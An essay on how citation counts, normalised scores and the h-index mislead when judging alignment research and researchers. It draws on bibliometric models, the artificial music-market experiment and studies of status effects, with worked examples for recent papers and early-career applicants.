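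Scores also become unstable when the comparison group is very narrow. If the theory paper's niche has only ten papers, the paper accounts for 40 of their 100 citations. Excluding it from the baseline lowers the average from 10 to 6.7 and raises its score from 4.0 to 6.0. A paper that is the only one in its niche always scores exactly 1, whether it has five citations or five hundred.

The field has no agreed boundary. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and looks only at robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The early bibliography included only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI. Its compilers warned that borderline work on subjects such as self-driving cars had a wider audience and could dominate a list of the most cited papers.

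### Citations for capability

Some of the best-known alignment methods also make AI systems more useful, and researchers may cite them only for that reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. The method matters for alignment because it can convey goals that are hard to write down as a formula. But the abstract also reports that it solved Atari games and simulated robot movement while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Someone who only wants a robot to learn faster has good reason to cite the paper, and a citation count doesn't distinguish that citation from one by a researcher worried about misaligned AI.

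InstructGPT's 13,000 citations probably include many of this kind. Strauss and colleagues observe that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent, and argue that company research favours safety work that also improves performance. They have a stake in this criticism because they want more research on harms from products already in use, but it is still a good reason not to treat citations to these papers as a measure of progress on safety.

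One remedy is to count only citations from other safety papers. Suppose one paper has 4,000 citations, 200 of them from safety papers, and another has 300, 240 of them from safety papers. The second ranks higher by this measure despite having far fewer citations in total. When a critic urged one of the bibliography's compilers to include more influential papers, the compiler considered total citations insufficient and wanted this kind of count, but he had no time to trace the citations of every candidate.

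Counting citations from safety papers separately would be easier now that language models can sort thousands of abstracts, but people disagree about what counts as a safety paper. The safety-only count also leaves out citations from engineers who adopted a method in ordinary products, and for some methods that adoption is how the safety benefit arrives. A split count is more useful than a total as long as nobody assumes that citations from outside the field are worthless.

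### Work from large companies

Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers from the five companies averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for those from the six universities. They divided each paper's citations among institutions by their share of its authors, so the gap does not come from giving companies full credit for joint work.

| Institution | Papers, after dividing credit | Average citations |
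|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |

Some companies have a much larger citation advantage than others, and Microsoft barely beats the University of Washington. Anthropic's citation counts are also not directly comparable, because OpenAlex had none of its papers and the counts must have come from other sources, which may include more citations. But Google DeepMind's papers did come from OpenAlex, and they still averaged more than three times as many citations as the universities' papers.

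The results are more mixed under ETO's broader definition, and a company's name is evidently not enough to attract citations. Microsoft's safety articles average 99.7 citations, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's at 90.3, but Meta's average 70.5, slightly below Stanford's 71.1. Amazon's average 59 and IBM's 45.

Company papers could also be cited more because they cover popular topics. Strauss and colleagues tested this with a regression that accounted for whether a paper was about safety and, if so, which of eight categories it belonged to. Company papers still had around a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for academic papers. Strauss and colleagues also give separate figures for eight areas of risk in deployed AI. Dividing citations by papers gives companies the higher average in six of them. In medicine, for example, the average is about 138 for companies and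 17 for universities. Some of these averages come from fewer than ten papers, so one highly cited paper could produce most of the gap.

Visibility may explain part of the remaining gap, since journalists cover the companies' products and many researchers read whatever the leading laboratories release. But the companies may also do better research, since they have more computing power and access to unreleased models. Companies also sometimes keep findings internal, and if they publish only their most impressive results, their papers will average more citations than those of a university whose researchers publish nearly everything. The study's only measure of quality was citations, so it cannot show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

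There is clearer evidence that affiliation affects which papers people notice when they compile lists. The early bibliography originally included AugMix, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another paper from that year with the same first author and four times as many citations. A critic pointed out the main difference, which was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that they found papers mostly by asking safety organisations and searching review articles, and he agreed that this was unfair to unaffiliated researchers. A reading list compiled this way can carry the advantage into citation counts, because its readers will cite the papers they found there.

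### Six well-known works

These distortions are easier to see in individual works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five co-authors released in 2016, describes open research problems, so it is convenient to cite for any author who wants to mention safety in an introduction. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask what happens if a trained model itself pursues an objective, and whether that objective could differ from the one it was trained on. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" began as a forum post about how measures fail when people optimise for them. Andrew Critch's "Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety" is a forum post that compares research areas by how much they could help prevent human extinction. Its karma comes from LessWrong's *Academic Papers* page.

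| Work | Where it appeared | Does it collect citations? | Does it collect karma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Preprint | Yes | Only through posts about it |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | NeurIPS | Yes | Only through posts about it |
| InstructGPT paper | OpenAI paper | Yes: about 13,000 (2025, database not stated) | Only through posts about it |
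| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Preprint, Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Yes | Yes |
| "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" | Forum post, then preprint | Yes: about 57 (Google Scholar, 2022) | Yes |
| "Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety" | Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Only where a database has indexed it | Yes: 206 (LessWrong, February 2026) |

Hubinger and colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a preprint and on both forums, so citations and karma each measure part of its audience. The Goodhart paper was easy to cite only because its authors spent roughly another hundred hours turning a post into a preprint.

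Readers cannot use the table to rank the six works, because karma and citations share no scale and the three figures date from different years. All six works are also famous, so range restriction would weaken any correlation between their numbers and their quality. A fairer comparison would take every citation count from one database on one day and count citations from safety research separately, but it would still miss most of the influence of Critch's post.

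## Why do citations pile up on some papers and reach others late?

A few US safety articles receive most of the citations in ETO's tables. They may be much better than the rest, but gaps like this can also come from cumulative advantage, in which early recognition brings further recognition regardless of merit.

### How recognition attracts recognition

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly observed that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. This happened mostly when the two wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. One physicist remembered being irritated early in his career when a famous man got the credit for something they had both worked out, and he suspected that he was now getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton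 called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. He gave the laureates' testimony some weight because they were admitting that they benefited.

He also thought the effect could be useful, because nobody can read everything. In psychology, about half of the research reports in core journals each reached 1% of psychologists or fewer in their first couple of months. A famous name helps readers choose what to read, so it can spread a good idea faster. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he added it, the student would get too little credit.

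Merton's effect depends on the author's reputation. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) models a process that depends only on how many citations a paper already has. A paper with $c$ citations gains new ones at a rate proportional to $c+1$, so a paper with 99 citations is ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with 9. The extra 1 counts publication as a first success, because otherwise a paper with no citations could never get any.

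Copied references could be one reason citations pile up on some papers. If authors find some papers directly and others in the reference lists of what they read, their chance of finding a paper through those lists is proportional to the number of lists it is already on. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind by Krapivsky and Redner. Such copying also gives authors a reason to inflate a paper's early citations.

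The simplest version of Price's theory is a game with urns. Each urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random and, if it is red, returns it with another red ball and draws again. At the first black ball, the player moves on to the next urn. After $n$ red draws the urn holds $n+1$ red balls and one black, so the chance of another red is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The chance of getting at least $n$ reds is therefore

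$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\dots\times\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If each urn is a paper and each red draw is a citation, then of 1,000 papers, about 500 get no citations, 91 get at least 10, ten get at least 99 and one gets at least 999. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. All the papers started out identical, so the differences come entirely from luck.

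Price extended the theory to a growing literature and predicted that in a one-year citation index, the number of papers with $n$ citations would fall roughly as $1/n^3$. He measured an exponent of 3.2. This doesn't prove that cumulative advantage is the cause, because other processes also produce heavy tails. *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes a rival explanation for skewed networks, that items grow multiplicatively at different rates. So the shape of the distribution alone cannot show whether the most cited alignment papers are much better than the others.

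Price thought that citations partly reflect a paper's quality. He estimated that a paper needs about 14 past successes to bring in one new citation a year, which is far too slow to explain how famous papers got started. He concluded that other researchers judge a paper soon after it appears and give it a first "pulse" of citations, which in most cases determines its later history. He took the size of this pulse as a measure of quality. On this view, cumulative advantage amplifies the first readers' judgement, so its fairness depends on how well they judged.

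### Adding fitness and age

In Price's model, papers never become obsolete. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, kept cumulative advantage but let papers age and differ in their appeal. Their formula for a paper's total citations at time $t$ after publication is

$$c(t)=m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, and $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30. Three parameters differ from paper to paper:

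- Fitness, $\lambda$, is how strongly researchers respond to the paper compared with other papers.
- Immediacy, $\mu$, determines how soon the citations arrive. The paper collects the bulk of them over a time of about $e^{\mu}$.
- Longevity, $\sigma$, determines how slowly they tail off.

Over a paper's whole life, $\Phi$ approaches 1 and the total approaches $m(e^{\lambda}-1)$, which depends only on the paper's fitness, $\lambda$. A fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations and a fitness of 2 gives about 192, nearly four times as many, because early citations attract later ones. This amplification matters only for papers with more than about 8.5 lifetime citations. Below that, a version of the model without cumulative advantage works equally well.

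Wang, Song and Barabási infer a paper's fitness from its citations and describe it as the community's response to the work. Fitness therefore includes any advantage from a fashionable topic or a famous laboratory, though readers can easily mistake it for merit.

The formula shows how misleading early counts can be. For example, two hypothetical papers could both have a fitness of 2 and a longevity of 1.2, but one could have an impact time ($e^{\mu}$) of two years and the other eight.

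| Years after publication | Citations of the fast paper | Citations of the slow paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3 |
| 3 | 76 | 15 |
| 10 | 155 | 65 |
| 30 | 186 | 139 |
| Eventual total | 192 | 192 |

After three years, the fast paper has five times as many citations as the slow one, although both will end up with the same number.

Something similar seems to have happened to the biology journal *Cell*. Its impact factor, an average based on citations to recent papers, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. Yet Wang, Song and Barabási estimate that the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and 2005. The impact time had lengthened from 2.4 to 4 years, so more of the citations came too late for the impact factor to include them.

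The model's ability to forecast citations for individual papers is disputed. Wang, Song and Barabási fitted it to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers had a citation count inside the predicted range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy if the ranges were wide.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got absurd parameters and enormous errors for 14.75% of papers. They found that the short-term citation count predicted long-term citations better than the model did. The original team and a new co-author replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting to random bumps in the early data. They said that standard corrections prevent this and that the model beats the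 short-term count even without them. *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (2014) also traces overfitting to the formula's exponential dependence on fitness. Guo and Suo (2014), in another *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, claimed that the model's derivation contains a mathematical mistake.

*Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about forecasting in general. It describes long-term prediction as "almost futile" because each lucky citation attracts others, and it puts the limit at two or three years. It also finds that chance matters most for low-fitness papers and that citations to high-fitness papers are more predictable. But an evaluator has to know a paper's fitness to use this finding, and a year or two of citations gives only a rough estimate. The formula is therefore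 more useful for explaining why early counts mislead than for correcting them.

### How large are the effects of popularity and status?

Citation records show only one version of history, so nobody can see how a famous paper would have done with worse luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by running an experiment with songs, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

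Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds, where people saw download counts, than among the people who chose independently. The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a random arrangement on a grid. In the second, people who saw the counts were shown the songs in a column with the most popular at the top, and inequality was greater. Each song's success also varied more from world to world than it did between random halves of the independent group. The differences between the social and independent groups were statistically significant in both experiments.

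Quality still mattered, if a song's popularity among independent listeners is a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs had the least predictable ranks. This suggests that a paper's exact position in the middle of a citation ranking means little, even if the ranking separates very good papers from very bad ones.

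*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The effect may be weaker in science, because citing a paper takes more thought than downloading a free song and researchers risk their reputations if they cite badly. Forum votes are more like the song downloads, since readers can cast them with a click after seeing a post's score.

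*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) gives more direct evidence on citations. It compares papers that biomedical scientists published before they became Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, a prestigious appointment in the United States, with similar papers by scientists who were not appointed. The appointment could not have changed what was in the papers, so any extra citations afterwards probably came from the author's new status.

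The magazine The Scientist reported that an award increased citations to its winners' papers by 12%, based on more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators. A paper that would otherwise have received 50 citations would get 56. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect small and short-lived. It is too small to explain why one paper gets ten times as many citations as another. But this is the effect of a single award to people who were already successful, and many smaller advantages could add up over a career.

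The effect was larger when readers had more reason to be unsure of the work. According to MIT News, the gains were greatest for papers in new areas of research and in lower-profile journals, and younger, less prominent scientists were more likely to benefit. Alignment is also a new field, and many of its papers appear as preprints without peer review, so a well-known author or laboratory may raise citations there by more than 12%, although the study did not cover alignment.

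Status has a much larger effect on funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above and just below the funding line in a €2 billion Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates. The two groups had almost identical review scores, but over the next eight years the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding, a gap of about €180,000. By 2018 they were also 50% more likely to be professors. The comparison applies only to applicants near the line, since those far above it may really have been better.

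Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the first grant helped winners get later ones by making new achievements possible. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes part of the gap in later funding to unsuccessful applicants no longer competing and winners having more resources to spend on new applications. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that an early grant led to more research income later. Winners as a whole had no advantage in publications or citations, but women who won gained citations and influence compared with women who did not win.

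An alignment funder who treats past grants as evidence of ability may be rewarding a researcher for narrowly winning a grant several years earlier. Researchers who accumulate grants do not always accumulate citations, so funding history is also a poor guide to how other researchers have used someone's work.

### Papers that wake late

Some papers receive few citations at first and many later, which cumulative advantage alone doesn't explain. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan named them "sleeping beauties" and described them by how long the early period lasts, how few citations they receive during it and how many they receive afterward.

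Papers that go uncited for years and are then cited often are extremely rare by strict criteria. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identified 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used different criteria, allowing a few early citations and five years for the later rise, and put the chance at about one in a thousand.

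Ke and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on such thresholds. Their beauty coefficient compares a paper's citation history with a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, $c_0$, to its peak year, $t_m$:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}$$

For each year, the numerator is the line's value minus the actual count $c_t$, and the denominator is that year's citations, or 1 if there were none. A paper whose citations rise linearly to their peak scores 0, and one whose citations rise quickly at first and then level off scores below 0.

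Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years (years 0 to 9) and then gets 10 in year ten, its peak. The line rises by one citation a year, so the paper falls short by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, then meets the line in year ten. These shortfalls add up to a score of 45. If the paper had received two citations in each of the quiet years, the score would be only 18, because the line would rise more slowly and the formula would divide each shortfall by 2.

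Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers, found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Their conclusion conflicts with van Raan's figures less than it seems to, because the vast majority of the papers still had low scores. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the formula has no threshold, so anyone who wants to count sleeping beauties has to choose one. It also notes that the 15 highest scores Ke and colleagues found were all above 2,000. The invented paper, with a score of 45, would be a mild case.

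Many of the most extreme sleeping beauties became highly influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson drew little attention for over a century. These papers often found their readers in another discipline. In physics, papers on the same topic tended to start attracting citations at about the same time, even if their authors had been famous all along. Wang, Song and Barabási give the example of Erdős and Rényi's mathematical work on networks, which became popular four decades later when network science emerged. Their model cannot predict such revivals because the cause lies outside the paper's citation history.

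Unusual ideas may also take longer to catch on. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early citation counts were a good guide to long-term counts for most papers, but not for those cited most in the long run. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (*Bias against Novelty in Science*, 2017) measured a paper's novelty by whether its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be top cited over a short window. Their citation counts also varied more.

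### Judging alignment work that is one to three years old

Funders and hiring managers in alignment often have to judge recent work, whose citation counts depend heavily on exactly when it was published. In the earlier worked example, the fast paper had 23 citations after one year and 76 after three. Dividing a paper's count by its age does not fully correct for this, because citations do not arrive at a steady rate. Comparing papers published within a few months of each other works better.

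How long to wait before judging a paper by its citations also depends on the subject. *Scale-free identity* reports that disciplines differ in how many years of citations are needed to predict a paper's rank 31 years after publication. Alignment researchers who fine-tune language models release preprints and respond to each other within months, so a two-year citation count may already contain useful information about their papers. It may contain very little about a theory paper with a small audience.

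Some alignment research could also start to gather citations late, for the same reason that the work on networks did. A paper about how a future system might deceive its developers may have few uses until someone builds a system that can do it. Researchers will then need the paper and may start to cite it, if they can find it. By contrast, a paper about a weakness in one popular chatbot may get many citations in its first year and very few after the developer replaces the model.

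*Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) tried to improve on predictions from early citations by adding the journal's impact factor. This is less helpful in alignment, where many papers never appear in a journal. The paper also warns that a method that is accurate for single papers may be biased when applied to a researcher's whole output. So adding up forecasts for a candidate's five recent papers may not give a good forecast for the candidate.

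Sleeping beauties are nonetheless a poor excuse for an uncited paper, because most neglected papers never attract many citations later. Ke and colleagues estimate that citations to nearly 90% of papers have already peaked and dropped sharply. Even if one neglected paper in a thousand becomes a sleeping beauty, which is the more generous estimate, and an expert's favourable reading makes this 20 times as likely, the chance is still only about 2%.

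A lack of citations matters less if a grant is meant to reward correct and original work, because an evaluator can judge that by reading the paper now. If the grant is meant to support work that other researchers will use, several years without citations are a warning sign, unless the evaluator can name a development that would make people need the paper.

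## When does the h-index mislead about an individual researcher?

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) as a way to compare scientists competing for the same job or grant. A researcher's h-index is the largest number $h$ for which $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each. Someone whose papers have 40, 9, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each, but fewer than five have at least five.

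Hirsch thought every alternative to the h-index had a flaw. A count of papers doesn't show whether anyone used them. Total citations can come mostly from a few hits with many coauthors, and the total gives too much weight to review articles. Citations per paper penalise productive researchers. Counting only papers with more than, say, 50 citations avoids these problems, but someone has to choose the threshold. The h-index has no explicit threshold and is easy to find in a citation database.

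The h-index can give too little weight to highly cited papers, because it can never exceed the number of papers a researcher has written. A researcher with three papers cited 5,000 times each has an h-index of only 3. Someone with twelve papers cited 12 times each has an h-index of 12, despite having about a hundredth as many citations.

Hirsch found that a physicist's total citations were usually three to five times $h^2$, and *On the time dependence of the h-index* (2012) also reports a very strong correlation between the h-index and total citations. For most researchers, then, the h-index adds little to the total. The two measures differ mainly for people with unusual records. Hirsch warned that the h-index undervalues someone with a few seminal papers and overrates someone whose papers mostly have many co-authors.

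*How good is the h-index?* (Borji, 2025) lists a dozen such shortcomings, with some examples. By Borji's admittedly rough figures from Google Scholar, John Nash, whose equilibrium concept is central to game theory, has an h-index of 13, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has 241. Borji also asked LinkedIn users which of three citation records they preferred, with h-indices of 100, 10 and 1. Half of the 83 voters chose the one with 10. This suggests that many people do not rank researchers by h-index, but it is weak evidence that the index is wrong, since the voters were self-selected and had no research to judge.

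### Equal gains can reverse a ranking

In *The inconsistency of the h-index*, Waltman and van Eck (2011) identified a problem that also affects ordinary records. Suppose researcher A has four papers with 4 citations each, for an h-index of 4, and researcher B has three papers with 6 citations each, for an h-index of 3. If both then add three papers with 6 citations each, A's h-index stays at 4 while B's rises to 6, so their ranking reverses even though they made the same additions.

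| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations before | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| h-index before | 4 | 3 |
| Citations after | 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| h-index after | 4 | 6 |

A was ahead of B and is now behind, although both made the same gain. The three new papers could even be ones that A and B wrote together. B's old papers had extra citations that didn't count towards B's index until B had more papers. A's index didn't rise because that would take five papers with at least 5 citations each, and A has only three.

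In one of Waltman and van Eck's examples, two scientists each double their output over a second five-year period, and their new papers are cited as often as their old ones. One scientist's h-index rises from 9 to 12 and the other's from 7 to 14, so their ranking depends on when they are compared. In another example, both members of one research group have seven papers with 9 citations each, and both members of a second group have six papers with 10 citations each. The members of the first group have higher individual indices (7 against 6), but their group has a lower joint index (9 against 10). A funder who used the h-index to rank both alignment researchers and their organisations could get contradictory results from the same papers.

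Waltman and van Eck's solution is to give each paper a score that depends only on its own citations, $c_i$, and add up the scores:

$$S=f(c_1)+f(c_2)+\dots+f(c_n)$$

Adding the same papers to two records then adds the same amount to both sums, so it cannot change which is higher. They cite Thierry Marchant's proof that almost every measure of total impact outside this family is inconsistent. The inconsistent measures include variants of the h-index such as the g-index, which is the largest number $g$ such that a researcher's $g$ most cited papers have at least $g^2$ citations in total. Leo Egghe invented the g-index to give more credit for very highly cited papers.

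Waltman and van Eck's preferred alternative is the number of highly cited papers, which Hirsch had rejected because its threshold is arbitrary. They reply that the h-index is just as arbitrary, because it compares a number of papers with a number of citations. Hirsch could equally well have required $h$ papers with $2h$ citations each.

Even a consistent measure doesn't settle how much a very influential paper is worth compared with a modest one. The two extreme records described earlier show how much this matters.

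| Measure | Three papers with 5,000 citations each | Twelve papers with 12 citations each |
|---|---|---|
| h-index | 3 | 12 |
| Papers with at least 10 citations | 3 | 12 |
| Papers with at least 50 citations | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of $\sqrt{c}$ | 212 | 42 |
| Sum of $\ln(1+c)$ | 25.6 | 30.8 |

All the measures below the h-index are consistent in Waltman and van Eck's sense, but they put different researchers ahead. An evaluator has to decide what kind of record the job or grant calls for before choosing among them.

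### Does the h-index agree with scientific awards?

An index that is inconsistent in principle can still identify good scientists. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, used awards to test whether the h-index does. They selected 4,000 highly cited researchers, 1,000 each from biology, computer science, economics and physics, and traced 1,848 awards to them, including Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and memberships of US national academies. About three quarters had no award. They then used Kendall's tau to compare rankings by h-index with rankings by number of awards.

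The average correlation between the h-index and awards fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because large collaborations list every member on every paper. Koltun and Hafner's preferred remedy is h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. A paper with 120 citations and 12 authors then counts as having 10 citations, even if one author did most of the work. The correlation between h-frac and awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019.

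The averages hide large differences between fields. Koltun and Hafner give these correlations for 2019:

| Field | h-index, Scopus | h-frac, Scopus | h-index, Google Scholar | h-frac, Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Computer science | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Economics | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Physics | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.28 |

Without physics, the averages would be 0.23 for the h-index and 0.30 for h-frac, a gap less than half the original. In computer science, the closest of the four fields to most alignment research, h-frac is only slightly better. If ties are left out, the computer scientist with the higher h-index had more awards in about 69% of pairs in Scopus and 74% in Google Scholar. For h-frac, the figures are 72% and 77%. The paper's title therefore overstates the problem for computer science. Giant collaborations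 don't fully explain the overall decline, though, because it remained when Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper.

Awards are also a questionable standard for testing the h-index. Committees choose winners partly by reputation, and their members can look up a nominee's h-index, so the index and the awards may agree for reasons that have little to do with the work. Awards can also raise the index, since Azoulay and colleagues found that a prestigious appointment increased citations to papers its holders had already published.

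Awards may favour h-frac in particular because most go to individuals. A physicist who did essential work in a collaboration of 3,000 people is unlikely to win a personal prize for it, and h-frac also gives that physicist almost no credit, so the two would agree even if both were unfair. Koltun and Hafner's results held when they gave rare awards ten times the weight and when they used random subsets of the awards, but these checks cannot detect a bias that all the awards share. Koltun and Hafner present awards as a sign of reputation, a more modest claim than saying they measure quality.

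### Does it predict future work?

Employers and funders mostly want to know what someone will do next. *Does the h-index have predictive power?* (Hirsch, 2007) reports that, for 50 physicists who started publishing around 1980, h-index after 12 years had a correlation of 0.91 with h-index after 24 years. This is weaker evidence of predictive power than it seems, because the index can never fall. A physicist with an index of 20 after 12 years will have at least 20 after 24.

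Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, worked out how much correlation this overlap creates by itself. Suppose that every researcher's index rises each year by a random amount, drawn from the same distribution for everyone and unrelated to anything they did before. The index after $t+\Delta t$ years is then the index after $t$ years plus some unrelated growth, and the correlation between the two is

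$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+\Delta t}}$$

For Hirsch's physicists, $t$ and $\Delta t$ were both 12 years, so the correlation would have been 0.71 even if their first 12 years had not predicted the next 12 at all.

Hirsch also ran a fairer test, which counted only citations to papers from the second 12 years. Those citations had a correlation of 0.60 with the earlier h-index, 0.53 with earlier total citations and 0.21 with earlier citations per paper. The h-index's lead over total citations could easily be chance in a sample of 50. But a correlation of 0.60 is useful. If the measures are roughly jointly normal, then of two physicists, the one with the higher h-index would get more citations for later papers about 70% of the time. In a second sample, of 27 physicists who had just become fellows of the American Physical Society, the correlation with the h-index was 0.49.

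Penner and colleagues used 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics to test a published model that forecasts a scientist's h-index from their publication record. The model seemed to explain about 75% of the variation in prominent physicists' indices 15 years ahead. They then simulated careers by drawing each year's increase in the index at random, and an even simpler model appeared to predict these better than the published model predicted the real ones. When they forecast only the increase in the index, which removes the overlap between its current and future values, the published model did much worse, and worst for the groups of younger scientists.

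They also compared papers from separate five-year periods of a career, counting only citations received within each period. Among prominent physicists, success in one period correlated weakly but statistically significantly with success in the next. Among younger researchers, the correlation was much smaller. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review that covers this study, calls the reliability of such forecasts for early-career researchers "nearly nonexistent".

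In a larger study, *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, Mazloumian (2012) tested ten indicators and found that they could forecast citations to a scientist's existing papers but hardly any of the variation in citations to future ones. The best single predictor was the scientist's current annual citation count, and adding the other nine indicators, including the h-index, helped little. Penner and colleagues suggest that their own results were somewhat better because they studied established scientists and missed people who had left research.

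Koltun and Hafner's forecasts of awards have a similar overlap problem. They report that h-frac in 2014 correlated at 0.33 with awards five years later, compared with 0.24 for the h-index. But they counted all awards won by the later date, including those already won by 2014, so the correlations partly measure how well each index matches past recognition.

### Long and short records

The h-index is a defensible measure for a researcher with a long record. It is simple, and one lucky paper can raise it by at most 1, even if that paper accounts for most of the researcher's citations. A high index requires many papers that other people cited, so it may capture sustained output. Hirsch found that 84% of the recent physics Nobel laureates he examined had an index of at least 30. Waltman and van Eck accept that Hirsch's 2007 study reasonably supports the index in physics, but point out that he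 did not compare it with a count of highly cited papers. *The h-index* (2021), an overview of the debate, finds that most assessments seem to be negative and objects in particular to using the index on its own.

This defence does not help much with alignment applicants who have been publishing for only a few years. Someone with four papers can only have an h-index from 0 to 4, so many applicants will tie. An applicant whose papers have 400, 90, 30 and 4 citations has the same h-index, 4, as one whose papers have 5, 4, 4 and 4. *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research valid across disciplines* criticises the h-index for producing ties among researchers in general, because it is always a whole number.

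In a short career, the index can also be little more than a count of papers. Hirsch's simplest model assumes that a researcher publishes $p$ papers a year and that each paper receives $c$ citations a year. After $n$ years, the index is about

$$h=\frac{c}{1+c/p}\,n$$

A researcher who publishes two papers a year, each cited 10 times a year, has an h-index of about 5 after three years. Doubling the citations per paper raises it only to about 5.5, but doubling the number of papers raises it to 8.6. Alignment researchers who work on popular topics may well have many more citations per paper than papers, so their h-index mostly reflects how often they publish.

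Hirsch suggested dividing the h-index by the number of years since a researcher's first paper, so that evaluators could compare people of different seniority. He thought a value of about 1 indicated a successful physicist and about 2 an outstanding one. Three years into a career, however, one more point on the h-index raises this value by 0.33. The starting date matters just as much. An applicant with an h-index of 4 scores 1.33 if their first paper came out three years ago, but 0.67 if they also helped with a minor paper as a student three years before that.

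Errors are larger when the database omits some of a researcher's work. A researcher with two preprints and fifteen influential forum posts has an h-index of at most 2 unless the database has indexed some of the posts. Koltun and Hafner note that Scopus does not index preprint repositories such as arXiv. The same researcher's h-index could therefore be 0 in Scopus.

Differences in h-index between topics remain even over very long careers. Penner and colleagues' sample included the 50 mathematicians with the most papers in a leading mathematics journal and 100 prominent cell biologists. The mathematicians had an average h-index of 20 and the biologists 97, although the mathematicians had started their careers 23 years earlier on average. An alignment theorist who proves theorems could be at a similar disadvantage compared with a colleague who fine-tunes language models.

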